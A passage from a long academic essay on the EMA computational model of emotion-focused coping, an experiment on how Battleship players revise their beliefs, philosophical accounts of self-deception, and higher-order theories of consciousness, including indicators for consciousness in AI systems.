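Positive reinterpretation raises the utility of a good side effect, such as morphine relieving suffering even though it may hasten death. The program looks first for good effects of the event itself, then for good effects further down the causal chain. If it finds one, it raises that effect's utility by a small amount, within a range the user has set. Dr. Tom's fear of hastening death stays the same, but his hope of relieving pain grows and could eventually become strong enough to be the emotion in focus.

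Gratch and Marsella suggest that positive reinterpretation could also change Dr. Tom's decision. A doctor who at first sees more cost than benefit in morphine might come to see more benefit and give it. With Dr. Tom's numbers, however, positive reinterpretation alone could at most make the benefit equal the cost. Both effects have a probability of 90 percent, so the benefit outweighs the cost only if the utility of ending the pain rises above 100, which is the top of the scale. He would also need some denial or distancing for the benefit to be greater.

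### Giving up an intention

A character can also stop trying. This strategy, called acceptance in the 2004 version, applies when the strongest appraisal concerns a threat to a state the character both wants and intends. The program drops the intention but leaves the preference unchanged. By 2009 the strategy is called resignation and applies when the character has little control.

Dr. Tom's record contains the intention that Jimmy's death not be hastened. If he accepts that he can't prevent it, the program deletes that intention. He still values prolonging life as much as before and still thinks the drug will probably shorten it, so the frame keeps its intensity of 90. Operators bring emotions into focus when they touch the related part of the record, and the planner keeps returning to goals the character intends to achieve. Once the intention is gone, the planner stops searching for ways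 to protect Jimmy's life, so operators touch that part of the record less often and Dr. Tom's fear comes into focus less often. Gratch and Marsella expect that he would then be more inclined to provide the morphine.

They see the same mechanism in everyday distraction. Someone with a stressful term paper to write might go to a party, where nothing requires the mental operations involved in writing it. The paper is still just as daunting, but for a few hours nothing brings it to mind. This relief is easily lost. If Jimmy's mother asked Dr. Tom directly whether morphine would shorten her son's life, the fear would return at full strength.

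The effect of dropping an intention depends on which one the character drops. If Dr. Tom stopped intending to give morphine, he would be changing his plan, and he would have good reason to be less afraid, as he would be, because he would no longer be about to do what he feared. Acceptance instead removes his resistance to the outcome without reducing the danger.

### Choosing whether to look

Two strategies, seeking and suppressing information, directly change what the character monitors. The program marks whether the character should keep checking if a proposition is true. The character seeks information by forming an intention to monitor the state that produced the appraisal, and suppresses it by forming an intention not to monitor that state. Gratch and Marsella's 2004 conference paper already listed both strategies, although the main article from that year did not describe them.

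Marsella and Gratch's pigeon simulation includes an example of seeking information. When the sound of the pigeon surprises the actor, the program turns her towards it. The sight of the bird surprises her again, so the program seeks more information and adds a possible attack to her record, and she becomes afraid. Looking makes her feel worse, at least at first, but it also lets her defend herself. In the rest of the scene, she copes through avoidance, planning and action. She never changes a utility or talks herself out of a belief, so the simulation is little help in understanding those strategies, which matter most here.

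Suppressing information keeps this kind of bad news from the character. The program gives this strategy priority when there is nothing more to learn or nothing can be done. Similarly, a patient might decide not to open a test result. That decision doesn't change the result, and it needn't change the patient's estimate of the risk.

### Three responses to a losing game

Dr. Tom's record is complicated, so several changes happen together. A simpler example shows wishful thinking, distancing and resignation from the same starting point. Maria is playing a game. She values winning at 20 and gives herself a 30 percent chance of it. By the intensity rule, her hope of winning is 6 (20 × 0.3) and her fear of losing is 14 (20 × 0.7). She copes with the fear because it is stronger. All three strategies are available because she has little control over the result. EMA has no rule for choosing between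 them here, so it picks one at random.

EMA raises or lowers a probability or a utility by a fixed percentage, but resignation is all or nothing. The step sizes in this table are illustrative.

| | Chance of winning | Value of winning | Intends to win | Hope | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before coping | 30% | 20 | Yes | 6 | 14 |
| Wishful thinking | 40% | 20 | Yes | 8 | 12 |
| Distancing | 30% | 15 | Yes | 4.5 | 10.5 |
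| Resignation | 30% | 20 | No | 6 | 14, but in focus less often |

Wishful thinking and distancing both reduce Maria's fear, but they have opposite effects on her motivation to keep playing. The expected value of playing on, which is the chance of winning times the value of winning, starts at 6. Wishful thinking raises it to 8, giving her more reason to continue, while distancing lowers it to 4.5, making it easier to quit. An observer might see the same relief on her face in both cases, and would learn more from whether she puts effort into her next move.

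The row for resignation leaves out a way that it could increase Maria's fear of losing. If she also stops intending the moves that would win the game, the probability rule ought to lower her chance of winning, which would raise her fear. Resignation would still help her if she thought about the game much less, but that would depend on how often something reminded her of it, and the board in front of her probably would.

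Standard decision theory keeps how likely an outcome is separate from how much a person wants it. In EMA, coping lets each affect the other. Maria cares less about winning because she is likely to lose, or thinks she is more likely to win because losing would upset her. Experimenters have tested whether people playing a real game do the same.

### What stops an agent from believing whatever it likes

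A program that lowers the probabilities of unpleasant outcomes could in principle lower them all to zero. Gratch and Marsella write that an agent shouldn't be free to wish away important beliefs or goals. They describe coping as an alternative way of updating probabilities and utilities that is psychologically plausible but unorthodox by the standards of logic and decision theory.

The main safeguard in 2004 is to make each change small. Denial lowers the probability by one increment, within a range that the user sets. If the program selects denial again, and no observation or other part of the record conflicts with the change, it lowers the probability by another increment. If events show that the agent is wrong, the program reverses the changes.

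How much protection this gives depends on how soon the evidence arrives. Suppose Dr. Tom's denial lowers the probability that morphine will hasten Jimmy's death in steps of 0.1. His fear goes from 90 to 80, then 70, and so on. It remains his strongest emotion until the probability falls to about 0.2, when it equals his distress of 20 over Jimmy's current pain. Until then, each time an operator touches the plan to give morphine, the same fear can set off another round of denial. The user's range or the coping threshold may stop the process, but an observation of the drug's effect can't, because he hasn't given it yet. By the time anyone could see whether it had hastened Jimmy's death, the changed belief would already have affected his decision.

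The 2002 program's protection of beliefs formed through perception or dialogue with teammates is stricter, because it blocks some changes before they happen. The medic's report puts the boy's injuries out of reach, but nobody has told the sergeant who caused the accident, and he has not settled it for himself, so he is free to blame the mother. The program limits intentions in a similar way. The sergeant can form an intention to take the boy to a hospital only because his current plan contains that action. (It also marks beliefs that came from coping as different from those that came from perception.)

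Later versions also restrict blame. The program can shift responsibility only to an agent with some causal connection to the event, so the sergeant couldn't blame a passer-by who had merely watched the collision.

These limits may make EMA's characters more reasonable than people are. Marsella and Gratch acknowledge that someone under extreme stress might cling to a belief against contrary evidence because it helps them cope. The 2004 article adds that people can protect a convenient belief by avoiding anyone who might disagree or by seeking out friends who will confirm it. Gratch and Marsella suggest treating the preservation of a belief as a goal in its own right, though they don't describe a program that does so. Suppressing information could also protect a belief, because a character that had lowered the probability of a threat and then stopped monitoring it would seldom make the observation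 that should reverse the change.

In the philosopher Paul Thagard's account, a person can change a belief only so far as the new one fits with their other beliefs and goals as a whole. EMA instead picks the most intense appraisal and looks for a change that improves that one. Gratch and Marsella suggest that the program could consider how a new belief would alter the character's emotions overall. To do that, it would have to work out how the character would feel if the belief were true, but EMA's record cannot represent such a supposition.

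## Do people cope as EMA predicts, and must they know they are doing it?

In 2009, EMA's designers and two colleagues tested whether real people change their minds during a game in the way EMA predicts for Maria. They used Battleship, a board game in which two players hide ships on small grids and take turns firing at squares on each other's grids.

### A rigged game

The researchers recruited 107 people aged 18 to 60 from the Los Angeles area through Craigslist. To stir up some emotion, they had people play for money. Some participants had signed up for $20 and learned on arrival that they could win up to $10 more. Others had signed up for $30 and learned that they could lose up to $10 of it. (Everyone went home with $30.)

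Each participant thought their opponent was another volunteer, but the opponent worked for the researchers. A hidden camera on the ceiling showed the opponent the participant's moves, so the opponent could control the hits and misses to make the participant win or lose as planned. When the researchers questioned participants afterwards, none said they had suspected this.

Participants answered questions on a computer at the start of the game, when one side had lost three of its four ships, and at the end. They rated from 0 to 100 how much winning mattered to them, how likely they were to win, how hard they were trying, and how strongly they felt emotions such as fear and hope. The coping study looked at changes in what players believed, wanted and tried to do, while a companion paper by Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009) covers how appraisals give rise to the emotions.

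A losing player feels bad and has little control, so EMA predicts wishful thinking, distancing or resignation. It picks among them at random, so a group of losing players should show some of each. The effects should also be stronger in players who care more about winning, because a player who hardly cares may never feel enough fear to start coping. Distancing should also be greater in players who care more because EMA cuts the utility by a fixed percentage. A 10 percent cut takes 9 points off a utility of 90 but only 3 off a utility of 30.

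### What the players did

The researchers excluded six sessions because of incomplete questionnaires or departures from the procedure, leaving 48 losers and 53 winners. The rigging changed players' expectations as intended. On average, players put their chance of winning at 55 percent at the start, and this fell to 27 percent for those who were losing and rose to 76 percent for those who were winning. Whether players stood to gain or lose money made almost no difference, so the researchers pooled the two groups.

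| EMA's prediction for losers | Losers | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Distancing: they care less about winning | Cared less | Cared more |
| Resignation: they try less hard | Tried less hard | Tried harder |
| Wishful thinking: the more they care, the more they overestimate their chances | No significant link, with a slight trend the other way | The more they cared, the better they rated their chances |

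The evidence for distancing is the strongest. Winners and losers differed significantly in how much they valued winning (p = 0.042) and in how that value changed during the game (p = 0.003). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call values below 0.05 significant. The second result matters more here because distancing is a change over time. It is also hard to explain with standard decision theory.

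EMA isn't the only theory that predicts this. The psychologists McGuire and McGuire had already proposed that people come to want an outcome less as it becomes less likely ("sour grapes") and more as it becomes more likely ("sweet lemons"). In EMA, only negative emotions trigger these strategies, so it made no prediction about the winners. The McGuires' theory covers both groups and fits the data better on this point.

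The results for resignation are in the direction EMA predicts but are not statistically significant (p = 0.079 for the difference between winners and losers, and p = 0.082 for the difference in how their effort changed). Effort is also an imperfect measure of what changes in EMA, which is whether a player intends to win at all. A player can try less hard and still intend to win. A player with no emotions might also sensibly put less effort into a game they were likely to lose.

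To test whether motivation made a difference, the researchers compared the third of players who cared most at the start with the third who cared least. Among losers, those who had cared most showed more distancing and resignation, as EMA predicts. Among winners, those who had cared least came to care more and tried harder, which accounted for the whole upward trend among all winners.

Some of this may be regression to the mean. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Keen players' ratings would drift down and indifferent players' ratings would drift up. If losing also lowers everyone's ratings a little and winning raises them, the two effects add together for keen losers and indifferent winners, and roughly cancel out for everyone else. This is close to the pattern the researchers found. Regression to the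 mean doesn't undermine the main result for distancing, which compares all the winners with all the losers.

### Why were the losers not more hopeful?

Wishful thinking matters most for Dr. Tom's case, and EMA's prediction about it failed. If anything, losers who had cared more at the start tended to rate their chances lower midway (correlation −0.23, p = 0.11), whereas winners who had cared more tended to rate theirs higher (correlation 0.46, p < 0.001).

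The researchers suggest that $10 and a game of Battleship may not matter enough to people, since in experiments by McGuire and McGuire, people engaged in wishful thinking only about events that mattered a great deal to them. EMA would then need a higher threshold for wishful thinking, but that would not explain why the trend went the other way. To explain the trend, they cite a theory that people in a bad mood examine evidence more carefully, while people in a good mood rely on rules of thumb. A keen player who was losing might then look harder at the board and see how bad things were. The researchers also suggest that losing may be hard to deny once three of a player's four ships have sunk.

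The test was not very sensitive. EMA raises the probability of winning by the same percentage however much a player cares, so it predicts a correlation only because players who care little may not cope at all or may cope with some other emotion. If EMA also picks among three strategies at random, many players will use one other than wishful thinking. A losing group could therefore engage in some wishful thinking without showing much of a correlation. We also can't tell from the average of 27 percent whether the losers were too hopeful. Their real chance was zero only because the researchers had rigged the game, which the players had no way to know.

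The researchers also propose that coping generally moves people towards a more positive emotional state, whatever their starting point. Losers who cared a lot felt better by caring less, winners who cared a lot felt better by becoming more confident, and winners who had cared little felt better by getting involved. This explanation is plausible, but it would have explained wishful thinking among the losers just as easily, so it needs a way to predict which change a given person will make. Individual results also varied a lot, and some players seemed to use only one strategy while others used a mixture.

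### A comparison with a clinical questionnaire

Before the Battleship study, Gratch and Marsella compared EMA with people's answers to the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, which psychologists use to assess how someone deals with stress. They presented the comparison at a conference in 2004 and in a journal article, *Evaluating a computational model of emotion* (2005).

The questionnaire describes stressful episodes, each in three stages. In one episode, you urgently need a document that proves your professional qualifications but can't find it. A few days later, it is still missing. In the end, you have to show your credentials in another, less satisfactory way. At each stage, you say how you would feel, how you see the situation and what you would do. Psychologists then compare your answers with the typical pattern for healthy adults.

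The episodes are either "loss" episodes, in which something bad may be about to happen, or "aversive" episodes, in which it has already happened but may be reversible. Each kind can end well or badly, and Gratch and Marsella entered all four versions into EMA. In their aversive example, a friend moves away and the character can join a club to have company again. Joining has a 66 percent chance of working at the first stage and a 33 percent chance at the second, and then it either works or fails. In the loss episode, the chance of the loss rises from 50 to 75 percent before it either happens or doesn't. In both, the thing at stake has a utility of 100.

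Gratch and Marsella checked EMA against nine trends in the questionnaire's profile of healthy adults. The model fully matched seven and partly matched the other two. For example, when the character's chance of regaining companionship fell, the response EMA proposed for the character changed from joining the club to caring less about companionship.

EMA partly failed to predict sadness. People reported more sadness in loss episodes, but EMA produced more in aversive ones. In an aversive episode the harm is already certain, so the program calculates distress, while a looming loss produces fear, which rises from 50 to 75 and then turns into distress if the loss occurs. EMA also partly failed to predict people's sense of control. People felt they had less and less control over a looming loss, but EMA gave the character none from the start because its record contained no action that could help.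 Gratch and Marsella say that adding such an action would solve this problem.

That ease of repair is a reason for caution about the seven matches. EMA's appraisals, like people's, showed more control in the aversive episodes, but Gratch and Marsella had given EMA a useful action in those episodes and none in the others. They acknowledge that their freedom in encoding the episodes may have biased the results. They also point out that the human data come from people imagining how they would respond, and that the profile averages many people together.

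The comparison has a bigger gap on belief change, because Gratch and Marsella didn't let EMA carry out the coping strategies it proposed at each stage. When it proposed caring less about company, for example, the utility of company stayed at 100. The comparison therefore tests when EMA turns to emotion-focused coping, but not whether the changes it makes resemble the changes people make.

### The same rating from different thoughts

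Even a perfect match between EMA's predictions and people's ratings would not show whether people cope by thinking about their own minds. Suppose a losing player rates the importance of winning at 80 before the game and 50 midway through. Like Folkins's volunteers, she may have thought about the situation ("it's only Battleship") or about her own state of mind ("I need to stop caring so much"). Either thought could produce this drop, and so could a process that involved no conscious thought.

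To rate how afraid she is, a person has to consider her own state of mind, so the Battleship players must have done this at least three times. But they did it to answer a questionnaire, which tells us little about how they were coping between questionnaires. Answering may also have changed how they coped. EMA doesn't have to report its state, because researchers can read its stored values directly. The experiments therefore compare a person's statement about her mental state with a number that represents the state itself.

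An experiment could get closer to an answer by making it harder for some players to monitor their thoughts, perhaps with a demanding second task, and checking whether they still distanced themselves from losing. But such a task would also make it harder to think about the game.

### Can people deceive themselves on purpose?

Philosophers have approached the question through self-deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), they disagree about almost every aspect of it, but it at least involves someone who seems to hold a false belief because of a motive or emotion, despite evidence against it. The person may also act as if they were somewhat aware of the truth.

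The traditional account models self-deception on lying to someone else. If I deceive you about the weather, I believe it will rain and intentionally get you to believe it won't. If I deceive myself, I am both deceiver and deceived, which leads to two paradoxes. The "static" paradox is that I must believe both that it will rain and that it won't. The "dynamic" paradox is that I must carry out a plan to mislead myself without noticing it, since a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

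Philosophers who keep the traditional account usually divide the mind so that the deceiver can hide something from the deceived. Donald Davidson proposed a fairly modest division, in which neither part needs to be a separate agent. If a Nazi official recognises that his work implicates him in serious evil, Davidson thinks this unwelcome belief can motivate him to acquire and maintain the opposite belief. The official wouldn't want to convince himself of his innocence unless he thought he was guilty, so the unwelcome belief has to survive. Davidson therefore puts a boundary between the two beliefs.

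Others go further, such as David Pears, who treats the deceiving part of the mind as a separate centre of agency, and Amélie Rorty, who describes a relatively independent part with its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Another approach spreads the deception over time. An official who has broken the law could destroy the records and write false diary entries, expecting to forget having done so. A year later, the official reads the diary and sincerely believes it. This approach avoids both paradoxes, but much self-deception seems to happen too quickly for it to explain. For example, a philosopher may read accurate criticisms in a rejection letter and remain convinced that the article is excellent.

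If self-deception works in any of these ways, it involves metarepresentation. Someone who intends to make themselves believe that they are innocent has an intention about one of their own beliefs, even if they are unaware of the intention.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the psychologist John Bargh and others that seems to show that people can pursue goals unconsciously and still adjust flexibly as circumstances change. If so, an unconscious plan to deceive oneself would need no special mental mechanism. But this research is controversial, and Funkhouser, Barrett and Doody doubt that it applies to self-deception. Even if it does, an unconscious goal of feeling calmer, or of believing something more comforting, would still be a goal about one's own state of mind. So evidence that people manage their emotions without noticing is not evidence that they do so without representing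 their mental states.

### Bias without a plan

Alfred Mele thinks most self-deception needs neither a plan nor two contradictory beliefs. Suppose Allison's daughter shows signs of learning difficulties. Allison badly wants her daughter to be fine, and this desire biases her into misreading the signs and concluding that there is no problem. She can do this without ever having believed there was a problem or tried to mislead herself.

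Mele lists six conditions that he considers jointly sufficient for entering self-deception. He added the last two in 2012 in response to critics.

1. The person acquires a false belief.
2. Their motives bias how they treat evidence that is, or seems, relevant to it.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, rather than through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence they have at the time better supports the opposite belief.
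5. They consciously believe there is a significant chance that the opposite is true.
6. They arrive at the belief through "reflective, critical reasoning", which they wrongly take to have been properly directed.

EMA's denial partly fits this account, since a desire changes a belief and the character doesn't plan to mislead itself. But it doesn't meet all the conditions. Denial changes the probability directly, without using evidence, so it involves no biased treatment of evidence. Suppressing information fits Mele's account better because it affects what evidence reaches the character. Dr. Tom's new estimate may not even be less accurate than his old one. If the studies that Gratch and Marsella mention are right and morphine doesn't hasten death, denial makes his estimate more accurate, though for a bad reason.

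Dr. Tom also can't be wrong about how well he reasoned, because his record contains nothing about his reasoning. This last condition is the only one on Mele's list that clearly requires a belief about one's own thinking. Some critics object that it would exclude people who never reflect on their reasons. Mele also offers the conditions only as jointly sufficient, so a person might deceive themselves without meeting all of them.

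José Luis Bermúdez raises a different objection. People want many things to be true without coming to believe them, so a desire can't be the whole explanation. Mele replies that people are also influenced by how much being wrong would harm them. For example, Josh loves a particular chocolate and would hate to learn that exploited farmers produced it. Wrongly believing that the chocolate is fine would do him little harm, so it takes a lot of evidence to convince him otherwise. If he worked for a fair trade organisation, the same mistake could damage his credibility, and he would take the evidence more seriously.

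EMA's model of denial does not take into account the harm a false belief could do. If Dr. Tom wrongly decides that morphine is safe, he may shorten Jimmy's life, and on Mele's account that risk would be a reason for him to be hard to convince. Wrongly deciding that morphine is dangerous would also do harm, because Jimmy would stay in pain. In EMA, though, the more Dr. Tom wants to avoid Jimmy's death, the stronger his fear is and the more likely the program is to use a coping strategy to reduce it.

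### Choosing beliefs by their value

*Computationally Modeling Human Emotion*, a later article by EMA's designers, acknowledges that the program can change a belief while ignoring the effects on related beliefs. The article points to a different model as a way to address this. Ito, Pynadath and Marsella published an early version of that model in 2008 and a journal version, *Modeling Self-Deception within a Decision-Theoretic Framework*, in 2010.

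Their model treats wishful thinking as part of making a decision. It first determines a desired belief state, which is roughly the beliefs that would suit the agent. It then biases the agent's beliefs towards or away from that state and chooses what the agent will do. For Dr. Tom, the desired beliefs might be that morphine relieves pain and doesn't shorten life. The model could shift his estimates towards those beliefs and then decide whether he gives the drug. EMA starts from the strongest emotion instead of a desired belief state.

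A model that can also bias beliefs away from what an agent wants might help explain what philosophers call twisted self-deception. For example, a jealous husband may decide on flimsy evidence that his wife is having an affair, although he badly wants her to be faithful. On Mele's account, he may be more afraid of being made a fool of than of accusing her unfairly. EMA's wishful thinking can't produce his belief because it only shifts beliefs toward comforting ones.

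A program could have a "desired belief state" without having any idea of its own beliefs, though the phrase suggests otherwise. It could compare sets of probabilities by how useful they are without representing any of them as beliefs. Ito and colleagues cite William Talbott, who argues that a single, coherent person can deceive themselves intentionally. In Talbott's account, the person does this because they want to believe something, so they do have an attitude towards their own belief, even if the program does not.

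### What overwriting a number leaves out

EMA avoids both paradoxes of self-deception. Dr. Tom's record has only one entry for the risk from morphine, and denial replaces its value with a lower one, so he never holds contradictory beliefs. He also doesn't have to hide a plan from himself, because the program that lowers the number isn't carrying out any intention in his record.

But many philosophers think a self-deceiver should show some sign of inner conflict. For example, Ellen says she is doing well in her biology class, but she never looks at her test results and hurries away when her teacher tries to speak to her. She also ignores an email with the subject line "your class performance", which she dreads opening. She seems to know that she is doing badly.

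EMA can reproduce some of this. After one small step of denial, Dr. Tom still thinks the harm is likely and is still very afraid, so he could look frightened while saying something reassuring about morphine. If the program then selected information suppression, he might also avoid finding out more, much as Ellen avoids her teacher. Mele explains behaviour like Ellen's in a similar way. To avoid her teacher, she needs only to suspect that she is doing badly, and she can suspect this while believing that she is doing well.

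His critics argue that suspicion isn't enough when what a person does seriously conflicts with what they say. EMA could not easily produce such a case. Dr. Tom's plans and his fear depend on the same probability, so if denial brought it close to zero, his fear would almost disappear and he would have no reason to avoid the subject. For him to calmly deny the danger while acting as if he were sure of it, the program would need to keep the old estimate and let it influence him.

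Some philosophers explain this conflict by giving the self-deceiver a false belief about their own mind. Richard Holton distinguishes self-deception from wilful ignorance. Someone who cheerfully admits to ignoring evidence because it would spoil a cherished belief isn't mistaken about themselves, so Holton says they aren't self-deceived. Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández say that self-deceivers are mistaken about what they believe. On their account, Ellen avoids her teacher because she believes she is failing biology. She sincerely says she is doing well because she believes that she believes it.

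This doesn't mean that Ellen set out to change her beliefs or noticed them changing. The thought about her own mind may result from the self-deception rather than help cause it, but on this account she couldn't deceive herself without it. EMA could store a low probability that Ellen will pass and raise that probability to make her feel better, but it has no way to record her mistaken belief that she already expects to pass.

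## What do higher-order theories require of a thought about one's own mental state?

Funkhouser and Fernández explain self-deception in terms of a person's mistaken beliefs about their own mind. Higher-order theorists use thoughts about one's own mind to explain why some mental states are conscious and others aren't.

Higher-order theories start from the intuitive principle that a mental state isn't conscious if the person is in no way aware of being in it. Philosophers call this the transitivity principle. David Armstrong, who developed one of the first modern higher-order theories, gave the example of a driver who realises that he has been daydreaming for miles. He must have seen the bends in the road, or he would have crashed, but he wasn't aware of seeing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* adds the clinical example of blindsight. People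 with damage to the primary visual cortex seem to be blind in part of their visual field, yet they are remarkably accurate when researchers ask them to guess whether an X or an O is there.

First-order theorists can accept both examples and explain them differently. One suggestion is that conscious perceptions are available to belief and thought, while unconscious ones only guide movement. Higher-order theorists think the difference lies in the person's awareness of the perception, but the transitivity principle doesn't specify what that awareness consists of. In *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2026) regards explaining that awareness as the main task of a higher-order theory.

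### A thought that one is in the state

David Rosenthal holds that the awareness is a thought. Raymont (2005), in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*, quotes his requirement that it be a "noninferential, nondispositional, assertoric thought to the effect that one is in that very state".

On Rosenthal's theory, a doctor's fear that a drug will kill her patient is conscious if she has a thought like "I am afraid". The thought must be nondispositional, or occurrent, which means she is actually having it and doesn't just tend to. It must also be assertoric, which means she takes it to be true, so wondering whether she is afraid isn't enough. Finally, she must think of the fear as her own.

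"Noninferential" excludes only thoughts reached by conscious inference. Suppose a psychiatrist's questions lead someone to conclude that he wants to kill his boss. He now knows about the desire, but he may not feel it, and Rosenthal doesn't want to count it as conscious. But if a man unconsciously infers from the spring in his step that he is cheerful, his cheerfulness is conscious on Rosenthal's view. Other higher-order theorists can reject this requirement and keep the rest of the theory.

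The higher-order thought is usually not conscious itself. If it had to be, it would need a third thought about it, and so on forever. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, raises the follow-up question of how an unconscious thought can make anything conscious.

Rosenthal points to cases where learning new concepts changes experience, such as a wine-tasting course that makes the same wine taste different. His critics reply that "oaky" is a concept of a quality in the wine, so the student may have learned to make finer distinctions about wine without thinking about her experiences at all. The example therefore doesn't show that higher-order thoughts cause the change, although the regress is no longer a problem.

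### Perceiving a state, or being ready to think about it

Armstrong and William Lycan compared awareness of one's own mental states to perception. On their theory, an inner sense scans a person's perceptions much as the eyes scan the world. When someone sees a red rose, the inner sense produces a further representation with a content like "seems red". This representation doesn't require concepts, so it can be as detailed as the perception it represents.

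Peter Carruthers objected that an inner scanner would be a physical device that detects physical events in the brain, so it is hard to see how it could detect an experience as an experience. It would have to infer this from those events, which would take machinery nearly as complex as the visual system. Lycan has since abandoned the theory for a different reason. He now thinks that attention to a first-order state is enough to make it conscious, and that there is little reason to suppose attention represents the state it selects.

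Carruthers also worried about how many thoughts Rosenthal's theory requires. Someone looking down on a city from a tower block can be conscious of trees, roads, cars and colours all at once, and the theory seems to require a separate thought about each perception. Carruthers proposed instead that a perception is conscious if it is available to cause such a thought, even if it doesn't cause one. It has to be available to a system that understands what experiences are, so being available to a planner or a speech program would not be enough.

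Rosenthal replies that being disposed to think something doesn't make a person aware of it. In an ordinary sense it might, since people know that wild zebras don't wear overcoats even though few have ever thought about it. Carruthers himself gave up higher-order theories in 2017 in favour of a first-order theory.

In self-representational theories, one's awareness of a conscious state is part of that state. Uriah Kriegel thinks that every conscious state includes a faint, peripheral awareness of oneself. Rocco Gennaro doubts that this is true of someone absorbed in putting together a bookcase. In Gennaro's version, an unconscious higher-order thought and its target form one complex state. Rosenthal questions what is gained by counting them as one state, since the two parts still have different functions.

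### What it takes to feel afraid

Most of these theories center on perception. In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, LeDoux and Brown (2017) apply the idea to emotion, mainly fear, by which they mean the conscious feeling of being afraid.

Neuroscientists often describe the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, as the centre of a fear circuit. LeDoux and Brown think it controls defensive reactions such as freezing, and contributes to the feeling of fear without producing it. When researchers flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to see it consciously, the amygdala and the body respond, but people don't report fear. People with damage to the amygdala can still feel afraid.

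Suppose you find a snake at your feet. Your visual system represents the snake, and your memory supplies the fact that snakes can be dangerous. LeDoux and Brown propose that working memory combines these into a representation that isn't yet conscious. A second representation, of the first one, makes you conscious of the danger. They call this second one a higher-order representation of a representation. It can represent a memory or an earlier thought as well as a perception.

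For you to feel fear, the representation must also include you. As LeDoux and Brown write, "no self, no emotion". They describe the self as a body of memories about who you are and how you tend to think and act. Including the self isn't enough, because your awareness that you are looking at a pencil also includes you without being fear. Fear also draws on a learned "schema", which is knowledge about threats and how people react to them. A racing heart can help activate the schema, and the amygdala usually adds its own signals.

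On LeDoux and Brown's higher-order theory, you aren't afraid unless you are aware of being afraid, and you can't be mistaken about which emotion you are feeling. On Lazarus's appraisal theory, an unconscious appraisal can produce an emotion, so someone could be angry before they notice it.

LeDoux and Brown describe appraisal theories as "higher-order in nature" because such theories depend on representing lower-order information again. This is a looser standard than Rosenthal's. The thought "That snake could kill me" uses visual information and is about the person thinking it, but it isn't about any of their mental states, as "I am afraid of that snake" would be. An appraisal of danger can therefore represent oneself without representing one's own mental states. LeDoux and Brown's own theory requires more than such an appraisal, since the higher-order representation is supposed to make the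 person aware of the lower-order one.

### Thoughts about states that don't exist

If a higher-order thought is separate from the state it is about, it could be wrong, or even occur when there is no such state. Rosenthal gives the example of dental patients who report pain during drilling although the relevant nerves are dead. He thinks that fear, noise and vibration lead them to believe they are in pain, and that this belief is enough for them to consciously experience pain. After the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration.

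Ned Block argues that such cases refute the theory. Suppose the patient's experience is just as it would be with a working nerve. The pain can't be the conscious state, because there is no pain. That leaves only the higher-order thought, but the patient isn't aware of having it. So the transitivity principle seems to be false.

Rosenthal replies that consciousness is a matter of how our mental lives appear to us, and that the higher-order thought determines this appearance whether or not the thought is accurate. Weisberg (2011) defends a similar view and readily accepts Block's charge that it abuses the notion of what an experience is like. In his 2026 article, Rosenthal adds that higher-order theories don't predict that we ever have higher-order thoughts about mental states that don't exist, so a theorist could stipulate that we don't.

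The stipulation would technically answer Block's objection, but Rosenthal doesn't rely on it, because he thinks real mismatches support his theory. In change blindness, for example, a person who fails to notice an obvious change in an object can be aware of seeing the object as it was before, even though their visual system has registered the change.

Block also doubts that merely thinking one is in pain could be as awful as pain. The dental patients don't settle this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, expecting pain might cause real pain, much as a placebo can relieve it. The patients' thoughts would then have a real pain as their target. Gennaro avoids the problem by requiring both the thought and its target.

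Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology*, look for better examples. In a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, people with damage to the primary visual cortex have vivid visual hallucinations. If first-order vision depends on that area, as Block is inclined to think, these people have visual experiences without the first-order states. But a first-order theorist could reply that other visual areas are enough to produce first-order states.

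Lau and Brown also discuss an experiment in which Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues showed people striped patterns. The researchers made the patterns stronger where people weren't paying attention, so that people were equally good at detecting them in attended and unattended places. People still said "yes, I see it" more often in the unattended places, including when nothing was there. In a second task, they rated unattended patterns as more visible although they were no better at judging which way the stripes tilted. Lau and Brown conclude that people's experience went beyond their first-order signals. It may be that only people's reports changed, although in a follow-up study the difference persisted when researchers told people after each trial whether they had been right.

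Misrepresenting a mental state is different from altering it. A doctor who is 90 percent sure that morphine hastens death might sincerely think, "I no longer believe that." Her thought about herself is false, because she still has the belief and it still affects what she prescribes. A second doctor's confidence might drop from 90 to 80 percent because the lower figure is more comforting. His belief about morphine has changed, perhaps for a bad reason, but he has made no mistake about what he believes and may not have thought about his belief at all.

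### Judging whether a signal is reliable

Some higher-order theories require much less than a thought like "I am afraid". In the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring, a mechanism in the brain classifies activity in the visual system as either reflecting the world or being only noise or imagination. A perception is conscious when the mechanism classifies the activity as reliable. For example, someone walking in fog may have a faint visual signal of a man ahead. The mechanism has to classify that signal as reliable or unreliable, but it needs no concept of seeing or of the person who is seeing.

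*From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (2021) describes a related computational mechanism. Many modules model what is going on, and the system assigns each a share of responsibility according to how well it does. In this model, a representation becomes conscious when it closely matches its input and the prefrontal cortex detects the match from the low entropy of the shares, which means that a few modules have most of the responsibility. The paper calls the model a blend of first-order and higher-order theory.

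Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, used theories of this thinner kind to draw up indicators for AI systems. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness. An AI system with more of the indicators is then more likely to be conscious, though no single indicator proves it. Four of them come from higher-order theories:

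- HOT-1: The system's perception is generative, top-down or noisy, so some of its perceptual activity may not come from the world.
- HOT-2: The system monitors its perceptual representations and distinguishes reliable ones from noise.
- HOT-3: A general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions guides the agent, and it has a strong disposition to update its beliefs according to the monitor's results.
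- HOT-4: The system codes perceptions sparsely and smoothly, which produces a "quality space" where similar perceptions lie close together, as orange lies closer to red than to blue.

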